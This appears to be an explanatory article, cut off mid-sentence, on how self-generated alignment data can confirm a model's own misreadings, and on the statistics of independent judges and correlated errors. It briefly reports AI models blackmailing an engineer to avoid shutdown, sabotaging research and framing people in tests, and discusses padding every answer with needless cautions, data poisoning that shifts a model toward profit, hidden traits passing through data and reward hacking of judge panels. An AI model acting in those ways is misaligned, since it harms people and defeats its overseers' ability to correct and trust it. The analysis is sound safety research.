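# Independent judges, cross-model critique and human audits of alignment data that a model writes for itself

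## How a model can come to confirm its own alignment data

Alignment data are the training examples and documents that developers use to teach a language model how to behave and what to value. People used to supply most of the judgment in these data by writing answers for a model to imitate or picking the better of two answers a model had produced. Developers now hand much of this work to language models. People write a set of rules, one model turns the rules into thousands of example conversations, the same model or a closely related one grades them, and developers train on the examples that score well. This is cheap, but if the model that writes the examples and the model that grades them misunderstand a rule in the same way, the examples pass and training teaches the misunderstanding. Such data are *self-confirming*, meaning that their flaws survive review because the reviewer shares the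 writer's assumptions.

The practice goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that used no human labels for harmlessness. As Anthropic described the method in a 2023 post, a model first learns to critique and revise its own answers against a list of principles. A model then compares outputs and chooses the more harmless one, and these choices replace human feedback during training. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which can be used to train later versions of Claude.

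### From rules to training examples

Alignment data starts from a *specification*, the written rules or principles that the data should teach. Some developers call theirs a constitution. Specifications vary widely in length. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, wrote lists of about ten first-person statements by hand. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, worked from the 2026 revision of Claude's constitution, which has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their pipeline is a good one to follow step by step.

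The *writer* is the model that generates the data, in this case Claude Opus 5. It extracted 40 principles from the constitution, then invented ten types of situation for each principle and ten concrete cases for each type, for a total of 4,000 scenarios in which somebody with a dilemma asks an assistant for advice. For each scenario, it drafted the user's message and a trial answer. A fresh instance of Opus 5 used the trial answer to spot what was unrealistic in the message, rewrote the message, and discarded the answer. The model then wrote a new answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its instructions, and another fresh instance revised that answer to fit the same section.

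A *judge* is a model that scores, accepts or rejects an item. Opus 5 did this too, marking each conversation from 0 to 10 for agreement with the constitution and from 0 to 10 for realism. A *filter* is the rule that turns such marks into decisions. Lowet and Kurzeja kept advice conversations with at least 9 for agreement and 8 for realism, and threw out any text that named Claude or Anthropic. They settled the cut-offs after reading a pilot sample by hand, so people did look at some of the data. Of the 4,000 scenarios, 1,960 ended up as training conversations. (Low scores were not the main cause of the losses. Refusals to draft a prompt, the filters on names and personas, and limits on stock phrases did more.)

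The last step is training, which adjusts a model's internal parameters to make the surviving text more probable. The steps vary by developer. Some have the judge rank two answers instead of scoring one. Others use the judge's score directly as a reward, so the model in training produces new answers and shifts toward whatever the judge scores highly. Many pipelines also include a *critic*, a model that describes in words what is wrong with an item. Someone can act on or dispute that description, whereas a judge may give only a number.

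### Where the loop closes

Suppose a developer wants its model to follow the rule "say how sure you are", meaning that the model should state settled things plainly and, where there is real doubt, say how much and why. The model writing the data produces 50,000 conversations, 35,000 about settled matters and 15,000 about open ones, but it reads the rule as "add a caution to every answer". When a user in the data asks how many days a leap year has, the assistant answers 366, but adds that it may be mistaken and the user should check. When another user asks whether it will rain on an outdoor wedding eleven weeks away, the assistant says that June is usually dry there and adds the same caution. The rule was meant to help users see which answers they can rely on, but they can't learn this from a caution that is the same in both answers.

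The example is invented, but the worry behind it is plausible. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns against "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats" and describes how a narrow lesson of this kind might generalize. A model that learns always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, could come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs.

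Suppose the 50,000 conversations now go to a judge that is the same model as the writer. The judge is instructed to check whether each answer follows the rule "say how sure you are". It looks for a caution and gives the answer a 9 or a 10 when it finds one. Suppose also that the writer left the caution out of 4 percent of the conversations, or 2,000. If these omissions are spread evenly, about 1,400 of them concern settled matters, where the developer wanted a plain answer. If the same model revises the data, it will add the missing caution. If it doesn't, the judge will give the plain answers low scores and the filter will drop them. Either way, the data lose about 1,400 correct examples and the average score rises.

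The loop is more closed when the same model fills more of the roles. In Lowet and Kurzeja's pipeline, one model wrote, revised and scored the data, but the models they trained came from other developers. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), one model fills every role. It reads a short persona description and writes a question that such a person might ask. It then writes two answers, picks the better one under a ranking instruction, and is trained to favor its own picks. The persona descriptions and the wording of the ranking instruction are almost the only outside inputs. The training was meant to improve general chat quality rather than obedience to a written specification, but the same design would work for either.

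More often, the roles go to different but related models. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents about the rules, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers for the reward. The three Claude models belong to one *model family*, a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. Assigning the roles to different models therefore doesn't establish that they interpret a rule differently.

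The loop can also run from one model to the next. *Reflect* (2026) describes, as an advantage, a "feedback loop" in which a model's corrected behavior in use supplies the training data for later models. If the corrections contain a misreading, the next model starts from it. Comparing a model with its own past gives limited protection. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) rewards a revised answer for improving on the model's own draft, and checks that the drafts are no worse than those of a frozen copy of the starting model. This guards against decline, but if the frozen copy already adds a caution to everything, the comparison will not penalize more cautions.

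In a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking for himself, said that if a constitution tells Claude to be ethical, then in some sense the word means "what Claude thinks it means when generating training data". He compared this to the view that a legal constitution means whatever the courts will in fact take it to mean, and offered it as one possible interpretation among others. If it were the only one, Claude could not misread the constitution, because whatever it wrote would be correct by definition. Anthropic's constitution allows for misreading, since it provides for extra guidelines where Claude "may be misunderstanding or misapplying" the text.

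Carlsmith also gives a reason to think the problem is smaller than it looks. He argues that models know what our words mean, so a specification need not define every term, and that the stakes are usually lower in truly borderline cases. The first point seems right about gross misreadings, since no current model would take "say how sure you are" for a rule about spelling. It is less reassuring about a reading that many people would find natural at first glance. The second point doesn't seem to apply to a caution on all 50,000 answers, which is hardly a borderline case.

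### Five kinds of flaw

A *local error* is a mistake in one item that the writer does not make consistently. For example, a model might write in one conversation that a leap year has 365 days, or in another that the chance of heads is 90 percent. Generating the item again would probably remove the mistake. Even the writer has a fair chance of catching it on a second look, because the mistake doesn't come from misunderstanding the rule.

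A *stylistic preference* is a habit of wording or format that the specification neither requires nor forbids. If most cautions in 50,000 conversations begin with "It's worth noting that", the phrase can become part of the trained model's voice, even though no single instance matters. Lowet and Kurzeja remark that "a same-model pipeline produces stock phrases". In their constitutional data, about a third of the system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) opened with the label "Deployment context:". They cut this and similar phrases to under 1 percent of records by deleting them mechanically, without a judge. A judge with the same habits might have rewarded the phrases because of *self-preference*, the tendency to rate one's own text higher than its quality warrants.

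A *misreading of the specification* occurs when the writer misunderstands a rule and applies that misunderstanding across the data, as with the caution on every answer. Each conversation can be fluent, accurate and polite, and can even look conscientious. Telling a judge with the same misreading to be more careful does not help, because it then checks more thoroughly for the wrong thing.

An *omission* is the absence of something that the specification requires. It can occur within one item, as when the assistant warns that it may be wrong about a medicine but never says which part of its answer is in doubt. It can also affect the whole set. Perhaps none of the 50,000 conversations ends in "nobody knows", and none shows the assistant holding to a settled fact while the user objects. Each conversation could still be faultless, so a judge that reads them one at a time would miss the gap. Choices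 at the start of a pipeline can cause such gaps. Lowet and Kurzeja deliberately concentrated the data on oversight, honesty and self-interest by steering the extraction of principles with a sentence about an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". A writer's tendency to favor certain situations would narrow the data just as much, without anyone having decided on it.

A *hidden trait* is a disposition that passes from writer to trained model through data whose text shows no sign of it. For example, a writer that tends to flatter could pass on that tendency through the conversations about leap years and weather, even if none of them contains any flattery. Maiya and colleagues cite work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on traits that spread through seemingly irrelevant data when the writer and the trained model descend from the same pretrained model. A sufficiently good reader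 can detect the other four flaws in the text, even if only by noticing that something is missing, but no reader, however independent, can detect a hidden trait that way.

### Random and systematic error

Developers can often generate more data cheaply, which averages out some mistakes but not those that every conversation shares. Suppose each conversation conveys a degree of confidence in its answer, and define its error as that confidence minus the confidence the evidence warrants. Write the error in conversation *i* as *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *b* is the same for every conversation and the *e*ᵢ are independent slips, as often too high as too low. Over *n* conversations, the average error is *b* plus a remainder whose typical size is σ/√*n*, where σ is the typical size of one slip.

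Suppose one slip is about 20 percentage points. The error left after averaging is about 2 points over 100 conversations and less than a tenth of a point over 50,000, so more data averages out this *random error*. But if the habitual caution makes settled answers sound 30 points less certain than they are, *b* is 30 points too low for those answers at any *n*. More data reinforces this *systematic error*, because the model trains on the same pattern more often, in more settings, and with fewer stray examples to contradict it.

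The distinction between random and systematic sorts the flaws fairly well, although training is not literally averaging and a model can memorize an odd example that averaging would cancel out. Local errors are mostly random, unless they come from a fact that the writer consistently gets wrong. Misreadings, stylistic preferences and hidden traits are systematic. Omissions across the set are also systematic when they result from the writer's choice of situations, because another 50,000 conversations from the same writer will tend to omit the same things.

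Filtering the data with a judge that interprets the rule correctly reduces both kinds of error. But if the judge shares the misreading, it removes correct exceptions along with local errors, so the remaining training data follows the wrong rule more consistently.

### What can count as outside

A fresh instance of the model that wrote an item has the same parameters, so it will tend to read the rule the same way and does not bring an outside perspective. It has no memory of writing the item, though, which may stop it from defending a particular sentence.

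Another model, especially one from a different developer, might judge the leap-year answer differently. But if the model that wrote the data also drafted the judge's scoring guide, and the guide scores each answer on whether it contains a suitable caution, a judge from any model family will approve the answer.

A person may know what the developer meant, which no model has access to. Someone who wrote the rule would need to read only a few of the 50,000 conversations to see what had gone wrong. A reviewer hired to check thousands of them, with the judge's score of 9 out of 10 on the screen, is less able to see the problem.

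Sometimes giving the same model a different task is enough to expose the problem. Instead of asking whether an answer follows the rule "say how sure you are", the developer can show the judge the answer without the rule and ask how likely the assistant thinks the answer is to be right. If the judge gives the same estimate for the leap year and the wedding weather, the cautions aren't conveying how sure the assistant is. The judge doesn't have to understand the rule to reveal this.

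Another approach is to fix the answer in advance. Before any generation starts, people write down that the leap-year question calls for "366" and nothing more, and they hide this decision from the model that writes the data. The data must then match an answer the model could not influence. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a related design on test questions, not on training data. The questions had fixed answers, and human reviewers judged them without seeing those answers. The reviewers had a searchable copy of the constitution and gave a written reason for each decision. Each reviewer had a separate set of 20 questions, so only one person reviewed each question.

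Setting answers in advance requires someone with the authority to set them. An article in Lawfare, crediting Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed, observes that no external, independent adjudicator settles disputes over how to interpret an AI constitution. For now, the developer decides what its own words mean, and where it hasn't decided, the model writing the data does so by default.

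## Records of working pipelines: who writes, who judges and who checks

Several research teams, one of them at Anthropic, have published step-by-step accounts of how they made alignment data. They usually name the models that wrote and scored the text, but say much less about how many items a person read.

### Anthropic's recipe

Lowet and Kurzeja adapted their pipeline from one that Anthropic uses on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They got the best results from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude did every step of producing this data, in much the same order as in Lowet and Kurzeja's pipeline, and a new instance of Claude did the final rewrite of each answer.

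That rewrite mattered most. Without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of test runs, and the team credits the rewrite alone with a 19-fold reduction. A second pass by the same model can evidently help a lot. But the tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, and a rewrite could reduce all of these while spreading a misreading of some other rule.

In an earlier, less successful attempt, the team had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests, each with a tempting chance to misbehave, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge confirmed that the assistant had resisted. Training on them lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering by the scores of a *preference model*, which grades answers during Claude's training from human feedback, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe this was because the preference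 model, which they describe as similar to Claude, was "not well calibrated on what appropriate behavior looks like" in such scenarios. They come close to reporting that their writer and grader shared a flaw, but they describe no experiment that tests this explanation.

Anthropic also had Claude write more than 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories. A new instance revised each document, and a scoring step removed the less consistent ones. The reviser had instructions not to penalize a document "for not being sufficiently thorough", since each was meant to cover only a small part of the constitution. This is sensible for a single document, but it doesn't address omissions across the whole set.

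Kutasov and colleagues don't say how many items people read, though their prompts suggest that somebody read quite a few. One prompt includes complaints that too many system prompts begin with "You are" and that users introduce themselves by name. Another bans a list of overused names, including Chen and Sarah. A reader can notice these problems of style in a small sample without checking any item against the constitution.

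Lowet and Kurzeja place the approach in the same line of work as two earlier methods, Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment (Guan and colleagues, 2024), the second of which also trains models on reasoning from written principles. They group it more closely with model spec midtraining (Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on documents containing material derived from the specification before alignment training.

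### Other divisions of labor

Almost nine-tenths of the text in Lowet and Kurzeja's corpus comes from 16,321 stories about AI characters who live up to the constitution. As with the advice conversations, Claude Opus 5 wrote and scored the stories, and the filter kept those that scored at least 8 out of 10 for both consistency with the constitution and quality. In the rare cases where Opus 5 refused to write a story, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote it.

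Lowet and Kurzeja then had Opus 5 produce a second corpus of about the same size from a handbook on careful work that doesn't cover ethics, honesty or AI. They trained a small add-on for the target model on each corpus and subtracted the handbook add-on from the constitution add-on. Formatting and phrasing that Opus 5 uses on any subject should largely cancel out. A misreading of the constitution would remain, because it appears in only one corpus.

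Maiya and colleagues used no judge to choose between answers. Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 Air answered each prompt with the constitution in its instructions, and the smaller model they were training answered the same prompt without it. Training always favored GLM's answer, even if GLM had misread the constitution.

After this stage, the smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, to fill in details of its character that the constitution doesn't cover. A reviewer could catch a reflection or conversation that contradicts the constitution, but would have no written rule for checking the added details.

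Maiya and colleagues used GLM again to measure the results, having it judge which character trait a response displayed and which of two responses was more coherent. They say that using models this way "may introduce bias and circularity", and that human raters and replication with other judges would strengthen the findings. Their warning is about the evaluations, but the same concern applies to the training data, since GLM wrote the preferred answers.

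*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) has a similar overlap between writer and judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion toward animals, then graded the trained models on a 26-question test of compassion. If Gemini has an odd idea of compassion, the trained models can learn it from the documents and score well for it on the test. Lowet and Kurzeja scored some of their tests with Claude Sonnet 5 and got qualitatively identical results from Opus 5, but this is a limited check because the two judges come from the same family and may share the same errors.

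### A judge from another developer

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added short first-person comments to about 51.4 million web documents, each comment assessing the text against a constitution. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the comments, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 judged samples of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped improve the judge's instructions.

At the start, six of the paper's authors completed 120 reviews of 83 trial comments from several candidate writers. They scored each comment from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity, grounding in the constitution and tone, then accepted or rejected it. They could comment on one another's reviews, and a discussion took precedence over any individual review it contradicted. The team revised Kimi's instructions about 50 times to bring its verdicts closer to the reviewers', and rejected changes that produced the right score for the wrong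 reason.

By the end, Kimi agreed with the reviewers on about 80 percent of accept-or-reject decisions. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55 over the revisions. With *p*ₒ at 0.80, a kappa of 0.55 implies a *p*ₑ of about 0.56, so Kimi closed a little more than half the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The team calls these figures illustrative, because people were still adding reviews and changing the guidelines during the process. Identical instructions could also produce kappas that differed by about 0.13 from one run to the next.

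The team then froze the judge and used an AI agent to tune each candidate writer's instructions against it. On a shared pool of 5,000 documents, Kimi accepted 95.4 percent of Qwen's comments and 88.8 percent of those from the lowest-scoring finalist. People might not accept 95 percent of Qwen's comments, because Kimi had disagreed with people on about one item in five and the tuning pushed each writer toward whatever Kimi would accept.

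*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* lists eight recurring faults that the tuning addressed. Some comments summarized a document without engaging with its values, and others had stock openings, badly formatted citations or the wrong grammatical person. The most common reason for rejection was that a comment failed to cite a concern the writer had raised in its analysis. None of the eight faults involves Qwen misinterpreting an article of the constitution. Qwen may rarely have done so, or Kimi may have missed the errors because it misinterpreted the same articles.

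Qwen generated all 51.4 million comments in the full run from scratch, so the 83 trial drafts that people had reviewed were not among them. The team describes no step in which Kimi accepted or rejected each comment. For the 300,000 conversations used later in training, the team improved the writing model's instructions with Claude Opus 4.6 and human inspection, and did not use Kimi.

The table compares the pipelines. "Outside model" means a model from a different developer than the main writer's, used somewhere in making the data.

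| Pipeline | Writer | Judge | Filter | Human review | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice conversations | Claude Sonnet 4, with a rewrite by a new Claude instance | None described | None described | No count; blinding not stated | None described |
| Kutasov and colleagues, documents about the constitution | Claude, with a rewrite by a new instance | A scoring step; model not named | Consistency with the constitution | No count; blinding not stated | None described |
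| Lowet and Kurzeja, constitution corpus | Claude Opus 5; Opus 4.8 for a few stories | Claude Opus 5 | Minimum scores, plus checks for product names, refusals and stock phrases | Pilot sample and random samples; no count; blinding not stated | None |
| Maiya and colleagues | GLM 4.5 Air, then the model in training | None; GLM's answer always preferred | None described | None described in the main text; people wrote the constitutions and some prompts | Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote more prompts |
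| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, comments | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Kimi K2.5, on samples | No quality filter on each item described | 120 reviews of 83 trial items; blinding to model scores not stated | Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, conversations | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | None described | Inspection while tuning instructions; no count; blinding not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 |

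### Why developers rely on one strong model

The clearest reason developers give for their choice of writer is quality. Lowet and Kurzeja chose Opus 5 because it was Anthropic's "most aligned" model at the time, citing the company's own report. Kutasov and colleagues wanted the most capable model that also behaved well on this kind of data, so they picked Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the misbehavior they were trying to remove. The choice of writer seems to matter, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that it substantially affects the trained model. But good behavior in tests is weak evidence that a model interprets every rule as intended.

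A limited compute budget, however, can lead a team to use different models for writing and judging. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* estimated that Kimi K2.5 would need about 1.7 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to comment on the 102 million documents originally planned, while Qwen would need about 22,000. Kimi required too much compute to write the data, but the budget did allow it to judge samples. Anthropic's advice data was only about 3 million tokens, and at that size the writer's compute needs probably matter little.

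Consistency is likely another reason, though this is an inference. The same model produced both of Lowet and Kurzeja's corpora in nearly the same way, so they could treat the reference document as the only substantive difference between the two. If a different model had written each corpus, the subtraction would also have included differences between the models.

Confidentiality and legal limits are also inferences, drawn from ordinary commercial practice. A developer that sends its data to a rival's model reveals its prompts and drafts, and perhaps unpublished rules. It can avoid this by running a model with downloadable parameters on its own machines, as the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* team did with Qwen. The rival's terms may also forbid using its model's output to train a competing model. That would be a serious obstacle to using the rival's model as a writer, and perhaps as a judge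 whose scores serve as rewards. It seems less serious if the model only flags a few hundred items for people to read.

### Gaps in the record

A pipeline description lists the checks the developer meant to run, but estimating how many flawed items passed them would require somebody to review a sample of the accepted data again. If a description doesn't mention human review, there may still have been some, since developers may leave out routine work. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organizations may find that details matter "in ways we haven't documented".

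Outside researchers have the same difficulty. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) note that details of data generation vary widely and are not always available. They built their own pipeline from the best public understanding of the method, and expect that it may not match what the leading companies do. Those companies may also come to rely less on people. In a post about automated researchers that try to fix alignment failures, Anthropic says that automating this part of training could soon become practical, but cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

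Even a small number of missed flaws could matter. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who assign ships according to a charter, then on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit, the figure fell to 13 percent. Both versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so asking them about it wouldn't have revealed the change.

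A filter that wrongly accepts 2 percent of items would sound excellent in a published description. But the experiment probably exaggerates the danger of such errors for most alignment data. The other 98 percent of its examples fit either motive, so only the 164 replacements distinguished between the two, and they all pointed to profit. Scattered errors should do less harm in data that mostly demonstrates the right rule.

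## Probability theory: when a second opinion adds information

To catch flaws that one judge misses, a developer can use a *panel*, a group of judges whose verdicts are combined by a stated rule, such as a majority vote. A panel's value depends on how good each judge is and on whether the judges make mistakes on the same items.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for panels in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each member is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. Then a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each judge misses 20 percent of flaws, a majority of three independent judges misses 10.4 percent and a majority of nine misses about 2 percent.

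Judges that never see one another's verdicts may still not be independent, because something else can influence them all and lead them to make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared distractions such as noise or heat as examples. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* argues that Condorcet's independence condition requires the truth (guilty or not guilty) to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that every juror saw, and adding jurors can't correct for misleading evidence.

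When judges score alignment data, the latest common cause of their verdicts is often the conversation plus the scoring guide. If the guide rewards a caution on every answer, as in the running example, judges can all make the same mistake, no matter how many developers they come from.

The competence condition is also easy to misapply, because judges can meet it on average but fail it on a particular rule. Suppose a data set covers ten rules equally, and every judge understands nine of them but shares the writer's misreading of the tenth. Each judge is right about 95 percent of the items under the nine rules and 5 percent of the items under the tenth, or 86 percent overall. That average satisfies Condorcet's competence condition, but the judges' errors are not independent, because they cluster on the tenth rule. Analyzing each rule separately might restore independence, since the remaining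 errors could be unrelated slips. But the judges then fail the competence condition on the tenth rule, where each is usually wrong and adding more judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It also describes a later theorem by Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which requires only that members be competent more often than they are incompetent. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases where circumstances favor the truth, plus half of any neutral cases. In the ten-rule example the limit is 90 percent, so a panel of any size gains at most four percentage points over a single judge, and it still gets nearly every item under the tenth rule wrong.

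### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

To measure how far two judges fail together, a developer can mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between the two judges' lists is called φ (phi). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses it to study panels of language models. If judges A and B miss shares *q*ᴬ and *q*ᴮ of the flaws, and both miss a share *q*ᴬᴮ, then over those flaws

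φ = (*q*ᴬᴮ − *q*ᴬ*q*ᴮ) / √(*q*ᴬ(1 − *q*ᴬ) *q*ᴮ(1 − *q*ᴮ)).

A φ of 0 means that the errors are uncorrelated, and a φ of 1 means that the judges miss exactly the same flaws. When both judges miss the same share *q*, the formula rearranges to

chance that both miss = *q*² + φ*q*(1 − *q*).

If two judges each miss 20 percent of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss 4 percent. If their misses have a correlation of φ = 0.4, both miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4 percent. The second judge then catches almost half of the flaws the first one missed, compared with 80 percent if their misses were independent.

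For larger panels, Kohli uses a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, who studied surveys. Ten people from one village tell a pollster less about a country than ten people from ten villages, and Kish's formula converts the first kind of sample into an equivalent number of the second. For *k* judges with an average pairwise correlation φ, the *effective number of votes* is

*n*ₑff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

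Nine judges with φ = 0.4 give the equivalent of 9 / 4.2, or 2.14, independent votes, close to the 2.18 that Kohli measured for nine real judges. Five judges give 1.92, and a hundred give only 2.46. The limit is 1/φ, here 2.5 votes, and it follows from the variance of the judges' average error. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average over *k* judges has variance σ²/*k* + σ²φ(*k* − 1)/*k*. Adding judges shrinks the first term toward zero, but the second approaches σ²φ, which is the variance of an average over 1/φ independent judges.

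The formula assumes all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, and its result depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth about 2 votes when judgments were scored as right or wrong, but between 4 and 6.5 human opinions when the measure was how varied their departures from human labels were. They also built a panel that became more varied by this kind of measure while its average opinion moved further from the human average.

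φ can fail to detect a misreading that all the judges share. If every judge approves every needless caution, their misses don't vary, and the formula for φ gives 0/0. A developer who measures φ on factual slips instead might get a low figure, because the misreading doesn't affect whether a judge notices an error such as giving a leap year 365 days. The effective number of votes would then be reassuringly high, but it wouldn't apply to the cautions.

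### Flaws that every judge misses

A *common blind spot* is a kind of flaw that every judge in a panel misses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a simple model of such failures for language models answering questions, and it carries over to judges. Every judge misses a share *c* of the flaws. On the rest, each judge independently misses a share *a*. The chance that all *m* judges miss a flaw is then

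*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*ᵐ.

The second term shrinks toward zero as judges are added, but *c* does not change. Suppose *c* is 10 percent and each judge misses 20 percent of flaws in total, which makes *a* about 11.1 percent. Two judges both miss about 11.1 percent of flaws, and three all miss about 10.1 percent. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 0.8 percent. Adding the second judge cuts the share of missed flaws by about 8.9 percentage points, while adding any number of similar judges could not cut it by more than 10.

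In this example φ is 0.44, but φ alone would not reveal the blind spot. Chen shows that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three judges each miss 20 percent of flaws, with φ = 0.4 for every pair. All three could miss as few as 0.8 percent of flaws, the same as under independence, if most missed flaws are missed by exactly two judges. They could also all miss as many as 10.4 percent, if the third judge misses every flaw that the other two both miss. To find the actual share, the developer has to count joint misses on items whose flaws it already knows.

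Chen's measurements suggest that real models tend to fail together more often than pairwise correlations imply. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. Seventeen failures is a small number, and the models were solving problems rather than judging data. Question format also mattered. On 79 graduate-level science questions, every question was answered correctly by at least one model in multiple-choice form, but when Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed on 10 of them.

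Chen links the difference to lucky guesses, which make it unlikely that every member of a large group will miss a multiple-choice question. A guesser is even more likely to be right when the only choices are accept and reject, so hard items alone might produce fewer joint failures among judges than among models that must write an answer. But a judge that misreads a rule isn't guessing, and will be wrong in the same direction each time.

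*c* also depends on which flaws the data contain. If 10 percent of the flaws are needless cautions and the rest are factual slips, a panel that shares the misreading has a *c* of about 10 percent. In the 50,000 conversations, the writer applied the misreading nearly everywhere, so most flaws are needless or uninformative cautions, and *c* could be close to 100 percent.

### Majority or unanimity

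A panel also needs a rule for combining verdicts. Majority voting keeps an item if more than half of the judges accept it, while unanimity requires all of them to accept it. The table compares the rules for judges that each miss 20 percent of flaws and wrongly reject 10 percent of sound items. The first two columns of figures assume independent errors. The last assumes that the judges share a blind spot covering 10 percent of flaws, which accounts for half of each judge's misses.

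| Rule | Flaws passed | Sound items rejected | Flaws passed with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| Unanimity of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% |

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 conversations are flawed and the judges' errors are independent. Majority voting passes 520 flawed conversations and discards 1,260 sound ones. Unanimity passes only 40 flawed conversations but discards 12,195 sound ones. If generation is cheap, the developer might accept that loss and write replacements. With the blind spot, unanimity helps much less, lowering the share of flawed conversations that pass by only three percentage points compared with a majority.

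Unanimity can also do harm when the judges disagree about what a rule means. Of the 35,000 conversations about settled matters, 33,600 contain the needless caution and 1,400 give the plain answer the developer wanted. Suppose one of three judges shares the writer's misreading, the other two understand the rule, and none makes any other mistake. Majority voting keeps only the 1,400 plain answers. Under unanimity, the misreading judge vetoes the plain answers and the other two veto the cautious ones, so none of the conversations survives. If two of the three judges share the misreading, majority voting keeps all 33,600 cautious answers. Unanimity again keeps nothing, which leaves a poor data set, but the missing conversations should make the developer look for the cause.

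Judges are rarely equally good. If one judge is right 95 percent of the time and a developer adds two independent judges that are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right only 88.9 percent of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the better one. This is a good reason to prefer one strong judge to a mixed panel under majority voting, provided that the strong judge doesn't share the writer's misreading.

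### Why selecting high scores concentrates shared errors

Many pipelines use scores as well as verdicts. A developer might generate 32 answers to a question, have a panel score each one, and train on the answer with the highest average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze what this kind of selection does to the judges' errors. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus two errors. One is an error *s* that all the judges share, and the other is a separate error *u* for each judge, independent of the rest. For *k* judges, the variance of the average error is

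Var(*s*) + Var(*u*)/*k*.

Averaging the judges' scores reduces their separate errors (*u*) but not the error they share (*s*). The judges' disagreement, measured as the average squared distance of their scores from the panel mean, has an expected value of Var(*u*)(*k* − 1)/*k* for *k* judges. This does not depend on *s*, so judges can agree closely and still all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that internal scores cannot reveal the shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. For example, the scores would be identical if an answer were five points worse and every judge overrated it by five points more.

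Selection makes the shared error matter more, because an answer can reach the top by being good or by benefiting from an error. Suppose that true quality, the shared error and each judge's separate error are independent and normally distributed across answers, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 10 points. The best of 32 answers would score roughly two standard deviations above the mean, averaged across judges. With one judge, a score at that level is 30 points above the mean, of which about 13.3 points come from quality, 3.3 from the shared error and 13.3 from the judge's own error. With nine judges, it is 23.3 points above, of which about 17.1 come from quality, 4.3 from the shared error and 1.9 from the judges' separate errors.

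The panel of nine picks a better answer than the single judge does, and its score overstates that answer's quality by much less. But shared error raises the score of the panel's choice more than it raised the score of the single judge's choice. Once the judges' separate errors have mostly canceled, an answer scores high by being good or by benefiting from a mistake that every judge makes.

A larger search increases the exaggeration slowly. Under assumptions that rule out very frequent extreme errors, Afrin and Shihab show that the top answer's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

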